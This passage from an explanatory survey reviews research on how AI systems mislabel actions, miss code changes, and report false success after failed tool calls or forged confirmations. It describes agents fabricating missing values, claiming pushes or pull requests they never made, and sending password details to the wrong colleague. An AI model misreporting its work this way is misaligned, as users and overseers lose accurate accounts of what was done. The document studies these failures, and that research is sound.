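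When the researchers showed the models a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of a clip, accuracy rose at each stage, as expected if the models guess less when they have more evidence.

None of this shows whether models use the evidence they have. In the truck and email cases, the best anyone can do is guess the usual purpose. A model that wrote "back up" when it could see the later edit would instead be failing to use evidence it had. To tell these apart, a test needs a case where the evidence is obvious and the usual answer is wrong.

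*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test with pictures. Its 554 minimal pairs each show an ordinary subject and the same subject with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Researchers test descriptions of program code in a similar way, by changing one operation. People chose the right count for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their mistakes on the altered pictures were the usual count for that subject.

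Bayes' rule does not justify answering "two" when a picture clearly shows a rabbit with four ears. Such a picture is very unlikely if the rabbit has two, so the evidence should far outweigh the prior. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, so its score on typical cases did not reveal this weakness. The researchers found that the models' internal activity contained at least part of the information needed for the right answer, and that their attention to the parts being counted was weaker when they gave the usual count.

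Simple remedies helped only a little. Warning the models that some pictures were altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised accuracy on those pictures by 4.3 percentage points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, also added 4.3 points. Turning on reasoning, which was off in the main test, added 3.8 points for the four models tested this way.

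Counting ears is very different from labelling a log, so these percentages can't be carried over to step labels. The kind of change that the models missed is still relevant. They gave the usual count for 22% to 36% of the pictures when the edit had added parts, and for 64% to 67% when it had removed parts. A refused paste also leaves something missing, since the file that usually appears in the folder isn't there.

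## Tests on program code: descriptions of intent instead of behaviour

Program code is closer to action logs than pictures of rabbits are, because it is a series of instructions that somebody wrote for a purpose, and people often ask language models to describe it in a sentence or two. These descriptions can go wrong in the same way as step labels, by giving the usual purpose of such code when this code does something else.

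Experimenters also have unusual control over code. They can change what a program does by editing a single character, while keeping its names, layout and overall shape the same. They can then run both versions to see whether the behaviour differs, and check descriptions against the results. If a model receives the whole program, missing evidence can't explain a wrong description of the change.

### Changing the code and comparing the summaries

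*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from software testing. Programmers sometimes put a small fault, called a mutation, into a working program to see whether their tests catch it. The researchers did the same to see whether a model's summary would reflect the change.

The tests used three kinds of mutation. A statement mutation removes, duplicates or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or another parameter, and a decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator, for instance from "greater than" to "less than". The model explained the original and the changed program in plain English, in separate sessions. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the person could identify the change from them.

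One function, get_min, returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that here keeps its smallest element at the front. The researchers changed it to return the last element. GPT-4 described both versions as returning "the smallest element in the heap", which is what a function with that name normally returns.

The study made 624 such comparisons on 62 programs. The researchers had written twelve of these with GPT-4's help, and they made 324 mutations to them. The other 50 were short programs written by people. The researchers made three mutations to each and gave them to both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

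| Programs | Model | Changes that a person could identify from the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions | GPT-4 | 76.5% |
| Single classes (data bundled with the functions that use it) | GPT-4 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | GPT-4 | 28.4% |
| Several classes running parts of their work at the same time (multi-threaded) | GPT-4 | 17.3% |
| Human-written, mostly single functions | GPT-4 | 49.3% |
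| The same human-written programs | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% |

Two of the researchers judged the first 324 pairs independently and agreed on 96.6% of them. The kind of mutation and its position in the program made no statistically significant difference there, but the program's length did. The median program had 60 lines when the change showed in the summary and 116 when it didn't.

GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 changes it was tested on, and 12 of those were statement mutations. This fits the finding from the altered pictures that models overlook missing parts more than added ones, although a statement mutation can also duplicate or move a line. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, where GPT-4 did worst. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so the error may be rarer today.

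In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 passed, its summary called the changed code a bug or used similar words. The researchers suggest it may have succeeded by noticing departures from familiar algorithms. If so, the improvement may not help much with the spreadsheet that someone copied as a draft, because copying a file to edit it doesn't look like a mistake.

### False statements and missing details

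A model failed this test if its summary contained a false statement about the changed program or was so general that it fitted both versions. These are some of GPT-4's results.

| Change to the program | GPT-4's description of the changed program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge sort no longer advances one of its indexes | The index increases | False statement |
| A hash table multiplies its size by its capacity instead of dividing | Size divided by capacity | False statement |
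| A shop program prints customers' carts instead of their wallet balances, but keeps the caption "Wallet:" | Prints customers and their wallet balances | False statement |
| A function that finds the root of a set no longer returns it | Finds the root, with no mention of what it returns | Too coarse |
| Merge sort splits a list at one third instead of halfway | Mentions the split and calls it a mistake | Passed |

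The root-finding example shows that the boundary can be unclear. Khatib and colleagues treat the summary as too coarse, but a reader would probably expect a function that "finds the root" to return it.

The published percentages combine both kinds of miss, so GPT-4 did not necessarily make false statements about 82.7% of the changes to multi-threaded programs. A plain-English summary of a long program has to leave things out, which probably explains some of the drop from 76.5% to 17.3%. The difference matters for step labels because a label like "Work on the customer file" would be too coarse to reveal a refused paste, but wouldn't lead a reader to conclude that a backup exists.

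More detailed descriptions can reduce the omissions. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined whether describing a program's behaviour in ordinary language would expose faults in code written by models, such as a program that drops records the user expects to keep. The descriptions would have exposed 156 of 191 faults in DeepSeek's code and 169 of 203 in Opus's. In 86% to 90% of these cases, a reader would need only the relevant line of the description and a few lines around it. These figures count the faults that a reader could recognise, and readers may notice fewer.

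### When a description of intent is useful

A model is sometimes right to look past faulty code to its intended function. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, collected 318 functions with real bugs from Java projects, along with the corrected versions, and asked 11 models to write tests for the functions. Given the faulty code, models wrote more tests that the faulty version passed and the corrected version failed. In those tests, the models took the bug for the intended behaviour, which is the opposite of what GPT-4 did with get_min.

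In one case, a function for comparing texts wrongly treated two identical texts as different when the program stored them in different formats. A model that saw the code wrote a test requiring this wrong answer. The researchers then warned the model that the code might be faulty, and had it describe what the function was meant to do and write tests from that description alone. The new test correctly required the function to treat the texts as equal. Across the whole collection, this method produced fewer tests that required buggy behaviour and more that exposed a bug. Giving the model the description along with the code did not help much.

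A programmer looking for bugs therefore needs a description of what the code should do, while someone relying on the code needs a description of what it does. Khatib and colleagues used the instruction "explain this code", which doesn't specify either kind, and this may account for some of GPT-4's misses. Jiang and colleagues clearly asked for the intended outcome, but a reader who sees only the finished label may still take it as a report of what happened.

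### Misleading names

Mutations change a program's behaviour but keep its names. Other researchers have instead renamed functions and variables without changing what the program does. A description based on the program's instructions should stay the same after this renaming.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced names in code either with placeholders such as "func0" or with names from an unrelated program. In one test, models had to choose between the correct description of the code and a description of the program the borrowed names came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

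| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so the instructions alone were enough to identify the right description. With borrowed names, the same three models scored at least 20 percentage points lower. When models wrote their own summaries, borrowed names shifted the wording towards the unrelated program, but the summaries were still closer to the correct description. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

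The researchers also replaced one name at a time. Changing a function's name damaged summaries more than changing the name of an input or a variable, even though the function's name appeared only about once in each piece of code. A function name is the closest thing in code to a step label, since it is a short phrase for a series of instructions. The researchers do not call this a purely causal result, because function names also differ from other names in their position and in how much they describe. Warning the models about altered names, and having them substitute placeholders first, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

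Names made little difference when nearby code showed the answer. When models were asked what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list, replacing its name with a placeholder or a name that suggested the wrong type changed their accuracy by at most about three percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

Meaningful names also mattered little for programs with a recognisable algorithm. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed such names from two collections of code and had GPT-4o score models' summaries out of 100. For classes with descriptive names, the score for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the scores for three other models fell by 11 to 20 points. For solutions to programming contests, the changes ranged from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 1. Contest programmers mostly use names of one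 or two letters, so there was less to remove.

One of the classes implemented the game Minesweeper. Without the names, GPT-4o described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game. The researchers rightly treat this as a failure to understand the program's intent, but a line-by-line description can still be accurate. A cautious labeller of the spreadsheet log might similarly write "Copy the customer file to another folder".

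The most harmful kind of name depends on the task. When the same researchers asked models to predict a program's output, the worst names for contest code were rows of nearly identical characters. These reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.9% to 68.7%, while names that suggested the wrong behaviour reduced it only to 82.3%. Names that look alike make a calculation hard to follow, whereas a plausible wrong name gives the model a different purpose to describe. On the larger classes, no one type was worst for every model.

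Models also misdescribe code that nobody has altered. For *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024), Java experts checked 411 summaries of such code by seven models and found at least one wrong description in 130 of them. One function, getJobID, accepts the name of a job but always returns −1. A model described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's ID. Complicated code accounted for 52.1% of the causes the experts identified, and reliance on names for only 13.2%. In the first round, checking took them half an hour or more per summary on average.

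People may react differently to bad names than models do. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment, who had to predict the output of short programs. Beginners were right 34.2% of the time with the original names and 26.3% with misleading ones. Their score with meaningless names was about the same, 26.7%, so the drop seems to come from losing the helpful names. The most experienced students improved from 40.5% to 55.6% with misleading names, but the groups were small and this may be chance. The two best models lost at most one percentage point with meaningless names and 11 or 12 with misleading ones.

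*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept a misleading name in code beside a comment that correctly described the operation.

### Rebuilding a function from its name

A programmer who knows only a function's name should be able to write a function that does the same job, if the name is good. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an automatic check. Its system, NomNom, names functions in programs that other software has generated from examples of inputs and correct outputs. These programs work on the examples but are hard to read, with function names like "g1" and "g2". NomNom used text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3.5 generation, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

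NomNom first runs the program on its examples and records what each function receives and returns. It gives these records to a model, which proposes a name. In a second request, NomNom gives a model only the name and the types of data involved, and the model writes a function to match. NomNom replaces the original function with this one and runs the examples again. If the program still gives the right answers, the name passes. Otherwise, NomNom requests another name, for up to 20 attempts.

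For one function, the model proposed the name "findLargestElement". The rebuilt version started its search from zero, so it would have failed on a list of negative numbers. The name passed because the examples included no such list. It was the right name, but the check could also pass a wrong one if the examples didn't expose the difference.

The researchers tried NomNom on 344 functions and compared its names with ones they had written. The original model was right 24% of the time. Adding the records of inputs and outputs raised this to 60%, and adding the check raised it to 82%. However, the check rejected so many names that the share of functions with a name fell from 97% to 42%. With repeated attempts and a better naming order, the final system named 76% of the functions with 79% accuracy.

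Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what the functions did, before any check on the names. The check also made mistakes, in one run approving 25 names that did not match the researchers' own and rejecting 82 that did. Some of the mismatched names were probably good, because the comparison relied on spelling. For example, it counted "countElementsMatchingValue" as wrong because the researchers had written "countOccurrencesOfK".

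*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) applies a similar check to full descriptions. A model rebuilds a function from its description, compares the result with the original and revises the description to cover any differences. After several rounds, 53.4% of the Python functions had adequate descriptions, judged by running tests on the rebuilt code. The model is also given the rest of the source file when it rebuilds a function, so a description can pass partly because the surrounding code supplies details it omits.

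### What students did with misleading names

Nazari and colleagues also tested whether better names helped people understand programs. Eighteen students who knew Python explained what the functions in four programs did and how they worked together. Each student saw NomNom's names in two of the programs and the original model's names in the other two. By the researchers' measure, comprehension was 18% with the original model's names and 76% with NomNom's.

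Of the original model's 12 function names, four were nonsensical and eight were misleading. The researchers judged that every student had examined the code critically, but the students dealt with the bad names in different ways. Some skipped the question. Others sensed that the name did not match the code but trusted it anyway. A third group rejected the name and tried to work out the function's purpose themselves, but in three of the four programs, nobody discovered what the functions were for.

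The researchers don't report how many students trusted a name they doubted, so the study shows that this happens but not how often. The code was also unusually hard to read. A student who couldn't work out what a function did had little to go on besides its name, and may have thought trusting it was better than leaving the question blank.

Another 18 students rated how well different names suited each function, and they could see examples of its inputs and outputs. Most checked the names against these examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students gave the original model's names an average of 0.11 and NomNom's 0.89. Rating a name is easier than explaining a program, so the two groups aren't directly comparable, but the second group could reject a bad name without first understanding the code.

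### From code to action logs

The changed get_min function resembles the refused paste in that the usual purpose still makes sense but the result is different. A model that overlooks the change in get_min could plausibly overlook an error message in a log too, because the usual result is much more common in both cases.

A complete program contains the instructions that determine its result, while an action log may contain only what the operator pressed. If the recorder took no screenshot after the paste, even a perfect reader can't tell whether the copy arrived. An experimenter can also run a program again to settle what it does, but repeating last month's clicks may give a different result if someone has since changed the folder's permissions. The percentages from code therefore can't serve as error rates for step labels, because those rates depend on what the recorder captured as well as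 on how well the model reads it.

Neither mutation tests nor NomNom's check can distinguish the draft from a real backup, because making either one involves the same actions and leaves the same copy.

The findings about names probably apply more directly to logs, which are full of file names, window titles and button captions. A labeller could give too much weight to a folder called "Backups", much as GPT-4 relied on the caption "Wallet:" after the program had stopped printing wallet balances. Replacing every name with a placeholder would prevent this but would also remove much of the evidence about what the operator was doing. An experimenter could instead keep the names and use a minimal pair of logs, as long as each log includes the result.

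## Failed actions whose labels read as if they had worked

Some interfaces take an AI agent's step labels from text the agent wrote before it acted. That text can't reflect the result, so a paste that fails gets the same label as one that works, however good the model is at reading logs.

### Labels written before the result

An agent that operates a computer usually works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, decides what to do, and writes a short description along with a command. The computer runs the command, and a new screenshot shows what happened.

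Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied runs of this kind in *OSWorld-Pro*. Each step in their data consists of a screenshot, the agent's reasoning, a plain-language description of the action, and the code that performs it. In one example, the code double-clicks a point on the screen, and the accompanying text ends with "I need to open the server folder".

The model wrote that sentence about the screen before the double click, so the first evidence of whether the folder opened is in the next step's screenshot. If an interface shortens the sentence to "Open the server folder" and uses it as the label, readers have to check the next step to see whether the action worked. In another run, Minimax M3 tried to close a window but missed the button. A label taken from its description would presumably mention closing the window, even though the window was still open.

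Nothing in this loop requires anyone to correct the text after the action. Temporal's summary field has the same weakness. An interface could instead rebuild each label from screenshots taken before and after the action, but it would have to wait for the second screenshot. Writing the description first is useful because someone watching the agent may want to stop it before it acts. The problem arises when that text is kept as the record of what happened.

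Suppose an agent tries to paste the customer file into a read-only folder and the system refuses. The agent reads the error, changes the folder's permissions and pastes again. The list of steps reads "Back up the customer file", "Allow changes to the folder", "Back up the customer file". The first and third labels are identical, although only the third step produced a copy. A careful reader could infer this from the second label. But if the agent had given up after the refusal and moved on to the mailing, the list would show a single backup and no sign that it had failed.

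### Verb forms

The wording of a label affects how much it gets wrong when the action fails. Here are four labels for the refused paste.

| Label | While the agent is trying | In the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Backing up the customer file" | True | Can still be true of the attempt, but sounds unfinished |
| "Back up the customer file" | Names the task | Names the task, but a reader may assume it was done |
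| "Backed up the customer file" | Premature | False |
| "Tried to back up the customer file" | Premature | True, and suggests a failure |

Someone can be backing up a file and never back it up, just as someone can be crossing a road and never reach the other side. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. It arises with verbs that have a built-in end point, which for "back up" is the existence of a spare copy. The end point of "pressed paste" is the key press, so the past tense is accurate even though the paste was refused.

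The rest of the display can also change what a label means. "Back up the customer file" with a green tick beside it means much the same as "Backed up the customer file". If a program adds the tick or changes the tense whenever a command ends, without checking whether it succeeded, a true label becomes false when the command fails. This reasoning rests on ordinary English, not on an experiment on how people read labels, although at least one user of an agent has believed a false log entry.

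### How often attempts fail

OSWorld-Pro gives a rough idea of how often such labels could mislead. It divides 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a chart to a workbook. For every step of an agent's run on each task, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was achievable, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

| What became of the subgoal | Share of subgoals | Average steps spent on it |
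|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | 23.1% | none |
| Attempted, but impossible in that environment | 2.0% | 18.8 |
| Possible, but the agent made no progress | 1.1% | 10.5 |
| Some progress, but never completed | 8.4% | 18.7 |
| Completed | 65.3% | 6.2 |

Agents failed to complete about 15% of the subgoals they attempted. If an interface gave each attempted subgoal one label that implied success, about one label in seven would be wrong. This rate is inferred from task outcomes because the study did not grade any labels. An agent may also describe a failed attempt accurately.

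Agents also took more steps on subgoals they never completed. Multiplying each share by the average number of steps suggests that about a third of all steps belonged to such subgoals. Many of those steps probably worked, such as opening a menu, so this isn't a count of failed actions either. But someone reading a list with one label per step would see steps from unfinished subgoals more often than the 15% suggests.

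The figures depend heavily on the agent. In a further test, a model judged the runs of 14 other agents. Among steps aimed at achievable subgoals, the share that made progress ranged from 32.3% for Qwen 3.5 122B to 89.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted. If an interface labelled each of those steps with its subgoal, about 40 labels in a row would name something that could not happen.

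A model may miss the problem even when it is shown the result. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received every screenshot of a run at once and identified the subgoals the agent had completed nearly as well as people did. But at its highest reasoning setting, it judged the subgoal impossible at only 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators.

### Reports after a visible failure

Most research on false success is about an agent's reports to its user rather than its step labels. A report usually covers more than one action, and the agent writes it after the results have arrived. If the report is wrong about a failure the agent has already seen, the error can't be due to when the report was written.

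In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of error by giving models a request and the record of a tool that had already failed. The 100 invented tasks covered failures such as a missing attachment, a crashed program and a refused permission. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, producing 3,600 responses. People marked every response for false success.

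The baseline instructions were to give an accurate and helpful answer. The second set added a requirement that the model disclose the limitation and not claim anything it hadn't observed or completed. The third set required an answer with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Model | Baseline | Told to be transparent | Structured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
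| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The 22.8% may not apply directly to labels, because only a fifth of the tasks had neutral wording. The others put pressure on the model, for instance by asking it to conceal the failure or forcing it to choose an answer. In the first three models tested, the baseline rate was 85.0% for forced choices and near zero for neutral wording, urgent requests and requests that hinted at an expected answer, so most of the remaining false successes must have come from requests to conceal the failure. The different kinds of wording were used with different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the gap.

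A model that labels steps is usually not asked to hide failures, so its situation is closer to the neutral tasks. But if it must pick from a fixed list of phrases, it also faces a forced choice, and it may label a failed export "export" much as the tested models picked an answer they had no evidence for. This is a guess about how the finding carries over, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

Models told to supply structured evidence also gave more useful answers, 98.8% compared with 74.9% at baseline. The third set of instructions changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which changes helped.

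### Failures without an error message

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, also gave models tools that failed, but varied whether the tool's reply indicated the failure. Each question required a value that only the tool could supply, such as a bank balance. In some cases the tool returned an error. In others it returned "ok" with unusable output, such as an empty result or a string of garbled characters.

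The main results come from 688 questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value the reply didn't support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason. Nearly all the dishonest responses presented an unsupported value.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral instructions | Dishonest, told to rely on the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
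| "ok", value blacked out | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "ok", value garbled | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "ok", needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "ok", empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "ok", reply cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Overall, 10.2% of responses were dishonest under neutral instructions and 14.1% when the model was told to base its answer on the tool's value. The rate reached 24.7% with the standard instructions of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. The researchers examined the instructions of nine toolkits, and none covered what the model should do when a tool failed.

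The top row may look worse than it is. The percentages count a response as dishonest whether the model invented a plausible sum or simply repeated the unusable content, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". A user would see at once that something had gone wrong in the second case, but not in the first.

Zhu and colleagues found many false successes after visible failures and Sethi and colleagues found almost none, probably because the requests in the two studies differed in pressure. When nobody pressed for a particular answer, models in both studies nearly always reported a failure that they had been told about.

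This suggests that a clear error message after the spreadsheet paste would help any labeller that works from the result. A program that drops the paste without a message is more dangerous, because the labeller has to infer the failure from a missing file. The finding about error messages seems likely to carry over to labels, since it concerns the information the model has when it writes. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because reporting a bank balance is a different task from naming a step.

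Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by making the model write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before its answer. But in both studies every tool failed, so a model that reported failure every time would have scored perfectly. Neither study therefore shows whether these remedies would make a model doubt actions that had worked. To find out, the researchers would need minimal pairs, with a matching success for each failure.

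### Actions that change nothing

An agent can also act on a mistaken belief that its previous action worked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send messages about passwords to two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson. After writing to Mike, it tried to open Mark's conversation, but its command was faulty and the screen didn't change. The agent assumed the conversation had opened and sent Mark's password details to Mike.

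The researchers saved moments just after an action had failed to change the screen as expected, and asked various models for the next action. The models acted as if the change had happened in 20.5% to 56.4% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate and two Llama models had the highest. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are probably out of date. Another model scored the responses, and its verdicts matched human ones about 76% of the time in a check that covered several kinds of error.

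This test scored actions, not labels. An agent that opens the wrong conversation but believes it is Mark's would presumably label the step "Open Mark's conversation" or "Message Mark". Either label would look right beside the instructions, and only the name at the top of the conversation would show the mistake.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the middle of a run, which is closer to a step label than a closing report is. An agent was looking up hotel addresses when one lookup returned an error instead of an address. The agent wrote "I have successfully retrieved all addresses" and made up the missing one. Most runs in this collection are synthetic, with a model inserting errors on purpose, so they can't show how often agents write such messages.

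The collection shows how hard it is to find the bad step afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but only 36 when it had to locate the risky steps and name the exact type of error, even though the scoring accepted locations up to three steps off.

### False confirmations

Sometimes the screen itself is misleading. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of ordinary websites, then repeated each one with a fault planted in the site. Some faults produced a false confirmation, such as a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. They ignored what the agent said and checked the data stored on the server. They designed every fault so that a competent user could detect it and work around it.

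In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an order, received a forged success response, and declared the run finished without checking the order's status. Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of the runs with this kind of fault. The forgery did not cause all of these failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites.

In 75% of these agents' classified failures across all the faults, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Of the faulty-site runs that an agent declared finished, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the agent. An agent can stop without claiming that it succeeded, so declaring a run finished isn't quite a false-success report. However, a crude search of the agents' final reasoning found words like "saved" and "done" in most of these cases.

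Writing the label later would not help with a forged confirmation, because "Saved the changes" would match the click, the server's response and the message on the screen. The agent would have to reload the page to see whether the change was still there. Three agents that worked from screenshots also failed for other reasons. Two of them mostly got stuck repeating the same action, so reloading the page would have helped them less.

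### Evidence that agents ignore

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so these percentages are less certain than they look. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out runs where an agent noticed a mistake in time and recovered.

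In one run from outside this sample, a single false belief affected many steps. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A label like "Wait for Alex's reply" would describe the agent's purpose accurately each time, but a reader would have had to go back to the original message to find out that nobody had asked Alex anything.

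### Evidence from everyday use

Controlled tests can't show how often people encounter false reports in their own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, several of them devoted to coding. A language model picked out 6,623 passages, from 4,367 posts, that described an agent doing delegated work in ways its user hadn't expected. Of these, 679 (10.3%) were about an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user, for example, found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

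The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of agent runs. People are more likely to post about unusual or annoying failures, and they can't complain about false reports they never noticed. The researchers say that the posts don't measure how common each failure is. When they later asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the one from Reddit. Those users rated misrepresented actions as relatively severe and hard to notice, though only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure.

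Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' closing reports with their logs. On average, a report covered about one logged action in eleven. This is unsurprising for a summary of a few lines, and a list of step labels would cover far more of the log. The false claims they found by hand are more relevant to labels. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no such command. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) when it had only inspected existing test runs and files.

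The study doesn't give a usable rate for such claims. A model judged 35.3% of all claims to be unsupported, but when the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. Most of the model's errors favoured the agents. The researchers reported the failed check and drew no conclusion from the 35.3% figure.

They did find that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. They measured this by reducing each plan, log and report to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. When an agent had followed its plan exactly, its report typically resembled the log more than the plan. Part of the correlation may come from the measures themselves, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report badly, but adjusting for the lengths of the three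 sequences made little difference.

This result is about the order and type of actions, and doesn't show that the reports were wrong about outcomes. But the agents had the results available when they wrote these reports, whereas a step label that an interface copies straight from the plan can't reflect anything the agent did differently.

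## Redundant actions and actions that serve another end

A label can also mislead when the action works. A labeller may write "Back up the customer file" when an identical backup already exists or when the copy is a draft. Neither case produces an error message or a missing file, so the labeller can make this mistake even if it reads every result correctly.

### Why one step can't show that it was unnecessary

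Suppose the operator opens the backup folder to check that the copy is there, then opens it again a minute later. "Check the backup" is a fair label for both steps. The second check was redundant if nothing happened in between, but sensible if the operator had just moved files out of the folder. That step looks the same in the log either way, so a labeller that works on one step at a time has to give it the same label.

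*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests a memory system for agents, counts an action as redundant only if it brings no new information, makes no relevant change and doesn't prepare for a later step. Repeating an action doesn't by itself make it redundant. Redundancy has to be judged over the whole run, because whether information is new depends on what the agent has already seen, and whether an action prepares for something depends on what comes afterwards.

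### Eighteen labels, none of them for waste

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of waste in 1,200 runs. In each of the 300 tasks, an agent had to fix a reported problem in an open-source project. The agents were Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, and the second ran with three different models.

The researchers first gave every step one or two labels from a fixed list of 18, which the table paraphrases.

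| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Explore the project's structure; read code; read tests; read documentation |
| Modification | Change the project's code; write tests; write tools; create files or folders; remove content |
| Verification | Run existing tests; run code the agent wrote; review the change |
| Git (version control) | Run other Git commands |
| Other | Finish the task; inspect the environment; reason without acting; delegate to a helper agent; anything else |

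A program assigned most of the labels by rule. Claude Code calls named tools, so the tool's name and the file's path usually determine the label. Mini-SWE-Agent types commands, which the program split into parts and looked up individually. For example, a command that prints a file counts as reading, and if the path looks like a test file, the label is "read tests". If any part of a command matched no rule, GPT-5.1 chose the label from the commands and the agent's accompanying thoughts. GPT-5.1 labeled 7.26% of all steps, but 31.17% of the steps by Mini-SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

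None of the labels means "unnecessary". In one run, one test still failed after the agent's fix because it checked for the old behaviour that the task required the agent to remove. The agent couldn't decide whether it was allowed to update the test. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times without changing the code again, until it ran out of steps. Under these rules, all forty test runs get the label "run existing tests".

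Hu and colleagues wrote three detectors that find such waste by comparing steps across a run. The ranges below cover the four combinations of agent and model.

| Waste | What the detector flags | Tasks affected | Average per task | Share of task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | A read of at least five lines, all of which an earlier read had returned | 64.33–92.33% | 2.15–6.37 | 5.01–11.41% |
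| Rewriting a script | A new script that shares at least 60% of its lines with an earlier one | 20.67–68.00% | 0.43–4.29 | 1.02–9.57% |
| Rerunning tests | Runs of the same tests with no change to the code in between | 49.67–83.00% | 2.09–5.29 | Up to 5.39% |

Between 79% and 98% of tasks contained at least one kind of waste. Together, the three kinds accounted for 6.86% of the cost with Claude Code and for more than 21% with each version of Mini-SWE-Agent.

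The detectors rely on the labels to find the steps worth comparing and the points where the agent changed the code, but the labels alone don't show whether a step is wasted. A test that runs again after a code change never counts as waste.

Between 48% and 73% of the flagged test runs were one step away from another run of the same tests, so a labeller that kept only the previous step in memory could catch many of them. Other repeats were much further apart. One agent read part of a file at step 22 and reread some of the same lines at step 194.

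The detector for tests would be an odd source of labels, however. When an agent runs the same tests several times, the detector keeps the last run, in case the agent based a decision on it, and flags the earlier ones. This gives a sensible total but marks the first run, which provided the information, as waste. The detector also can't flag a run until the agent repeats it.

### Repeated steps that had a purpose

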